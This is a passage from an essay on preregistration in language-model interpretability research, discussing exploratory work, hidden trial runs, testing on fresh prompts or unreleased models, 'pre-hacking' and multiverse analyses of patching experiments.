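This difference is too large to be an accident of sampling, but it does not isolate the effect of writing a plan. Researchers who choose the format may be more careful or may be testing less likely hypotheses. Many registered reports are replications of doubtful findings. The format also guarantees publication, including for null results that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Even if registered reports cause the whole difference, their effect combines those of a fixed plan, early review and a promise to publish. The preregistered interpretability preprints of 2026 mostly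 have only the fixed plan. Machine learning researchers tried the full format at NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021.

Evidence on plans without a publication guarantee is mixed. Maziarz cites a study of field experiments in economics that concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can reduce the selective search for significant results. But a review of preregistered psychology experiments found that about half did not report every registered hypothesis. Another review compared plans with papers across 300 studies and found that the plans often lacked detail and the papers often had undisclosed departures from them. These failures are a reason to number each criterion and give it a row in the results table, so that omissions are easy to see.

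### If most of the work is exploratory

Interpretability researchers might reasonably object that their field is still working out what to look for. Many useful findings came from following up something unexpected, and a plan written too early would either hinder that work or be too vague to constrain it. Specifying a test precisely also doesn't make up for a poorly conceived claim, and Maziarz cites critics who think that psychology needs better theories more than it needs preregistration.

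Researchers do not need to preregister exploratory work. One of Hofman and colleagues' students worried that the forms would have ruled out an earlier project on transformers, then realised that the project had been exploratory and needed no plan. A paper can be entirely exploratory if it presents its conclusions as hypotheses. But if researchers explore 32 layers, pick one and conclude that "this layer controls sentiment", they are making a confirmatory claim, which they need to test on new prompts. This usually adds little work once they have built the tools.

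### Secret trial runs

Horton, Filippas and Manning made a different objection in a 2023 paper on simulating people with language models. They thought preregistration made sense when experiments were expensive, but saw little to gain from it when a run cost a dollar and took half a minute. A researcher can run the whole study, see that it works and register it the next day.

Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are easy to run, because researchers can try more versions of a study without leaving a trace. The template asks researchers to state that data collection has not begun and to disclose their pilot work. Researchers can still lie, although a false statement is riskier than an omission. Publishing the code is not a substitute for preregistration, because it lets others repeat the final analysis but does not reveal the abandoned ones.

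Running the registered test on fresh prompts protects against false passes even when a researcher hides earlier attempts. Suppose a claim is false and each version of the test has a 5 per cent chance of passing by accident. A researcher who secretly tries 20 independent versions has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. If the registered test uses the same prompts, that version will pass again. On fresh prompts it has only a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the overall chance of a false pass falls to about 3 per cent.

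The prompts have to be ones that the researcher has not seen and the script has not been run on. One way to ensure this is to register the program that generates them and seed it with a number that does not exist yet, such as the result of a public lottery the following week. The researcher could still run the program with thousands of other seeds and learn roughly what the result will be. But a result that holds across thousands of seeds is true of the prompts the program generates rather than a fluke, though a different kind of prompt might give a different result.

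Testing on a model the researchers have not yet used is stricter. If the plan predates the model's release, nobody outside the company that made it could have secretly tried the experiment first. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Thomas, Gligoric and Shah to preregister for "the next LLM" in studies that use model-generated data to test hypotheses. A new model can overturn a formula that fitted all the earlier ones, as Pinto's failed prediction for Gemma-3-12B shows. Because a new model has different layers and directions, the plan must include a procedure for finding them, such as fitting a direction on one set of prompts and choosing the layer where a probe is most accurate. Failure on a new model counts against a general claim about language models, but a claim about the original model could still be true.

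### Gaming the plan and reporting every reasonable analysis

Maziarz argues that preregistration would not solve the problem even if everyone followed perfect plans. Results often depend on small design choices, and experienced researchers know which choices favour which results. A drug's sponsor, for example, can register a trial that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit. Maziarz calls such practices "pre-hacking". Journals also reward novelty, which gives teams a reason to register designs that differ from published ones, and the literature fills with sound studies that contradict each other.

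Interpretability researchers could use the same tactic. A researcher who wants to show that facts are stored in a narrow band of layers could register a patching study with Gaussian noise, knowing that noise produced a sharper peak than word replacement in Zhang and Nanda's experiments. Even if the plan were complete and the researcher followed it exactly, the result would still reflect the choice of noise.

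A multiverse analysis addresses this by running every reasonable version of an analysis and reporting all the results. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a human tendency to make estimates that lean towards a number seen beforehand. The experiment was run in 2,430 versions, which varied the model, the system prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Someone could have picked three models that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

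This remedy is practical when experiments are quick to run. For the patching study described earlier, a researcher could often run all 36 versions in a day. Those versions test six different claims, one for each combination of the two patching directions and three window sizes. Each claim has six versions, because it can be tested with any of the three metrics and either kind of corruption. Averaging all 36 results would mix different claims, so the average would not measure the support for any one of them.

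The plan also has to specify how to combine the versions. It could name one main analysis that decides the claim, and require a recovery above 0.50 in at least five of the six versions before the paper may call the result robust. The versions share prompts and activations, so five passes are not five independent confirmations. Averaging the versions is a poor rule if some methods are worse than others. If noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms, as Zhang and Nanda suspect, including it in the average adds error, and a disagreement between noise and word replacement may be better evidence about noise as a method than about the claim.

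Researchers can also game a multiverse analysis by filling it with versions they expect to pass. A critic of the claim could help prevent this by proposing some of the versions before anyone runs them.
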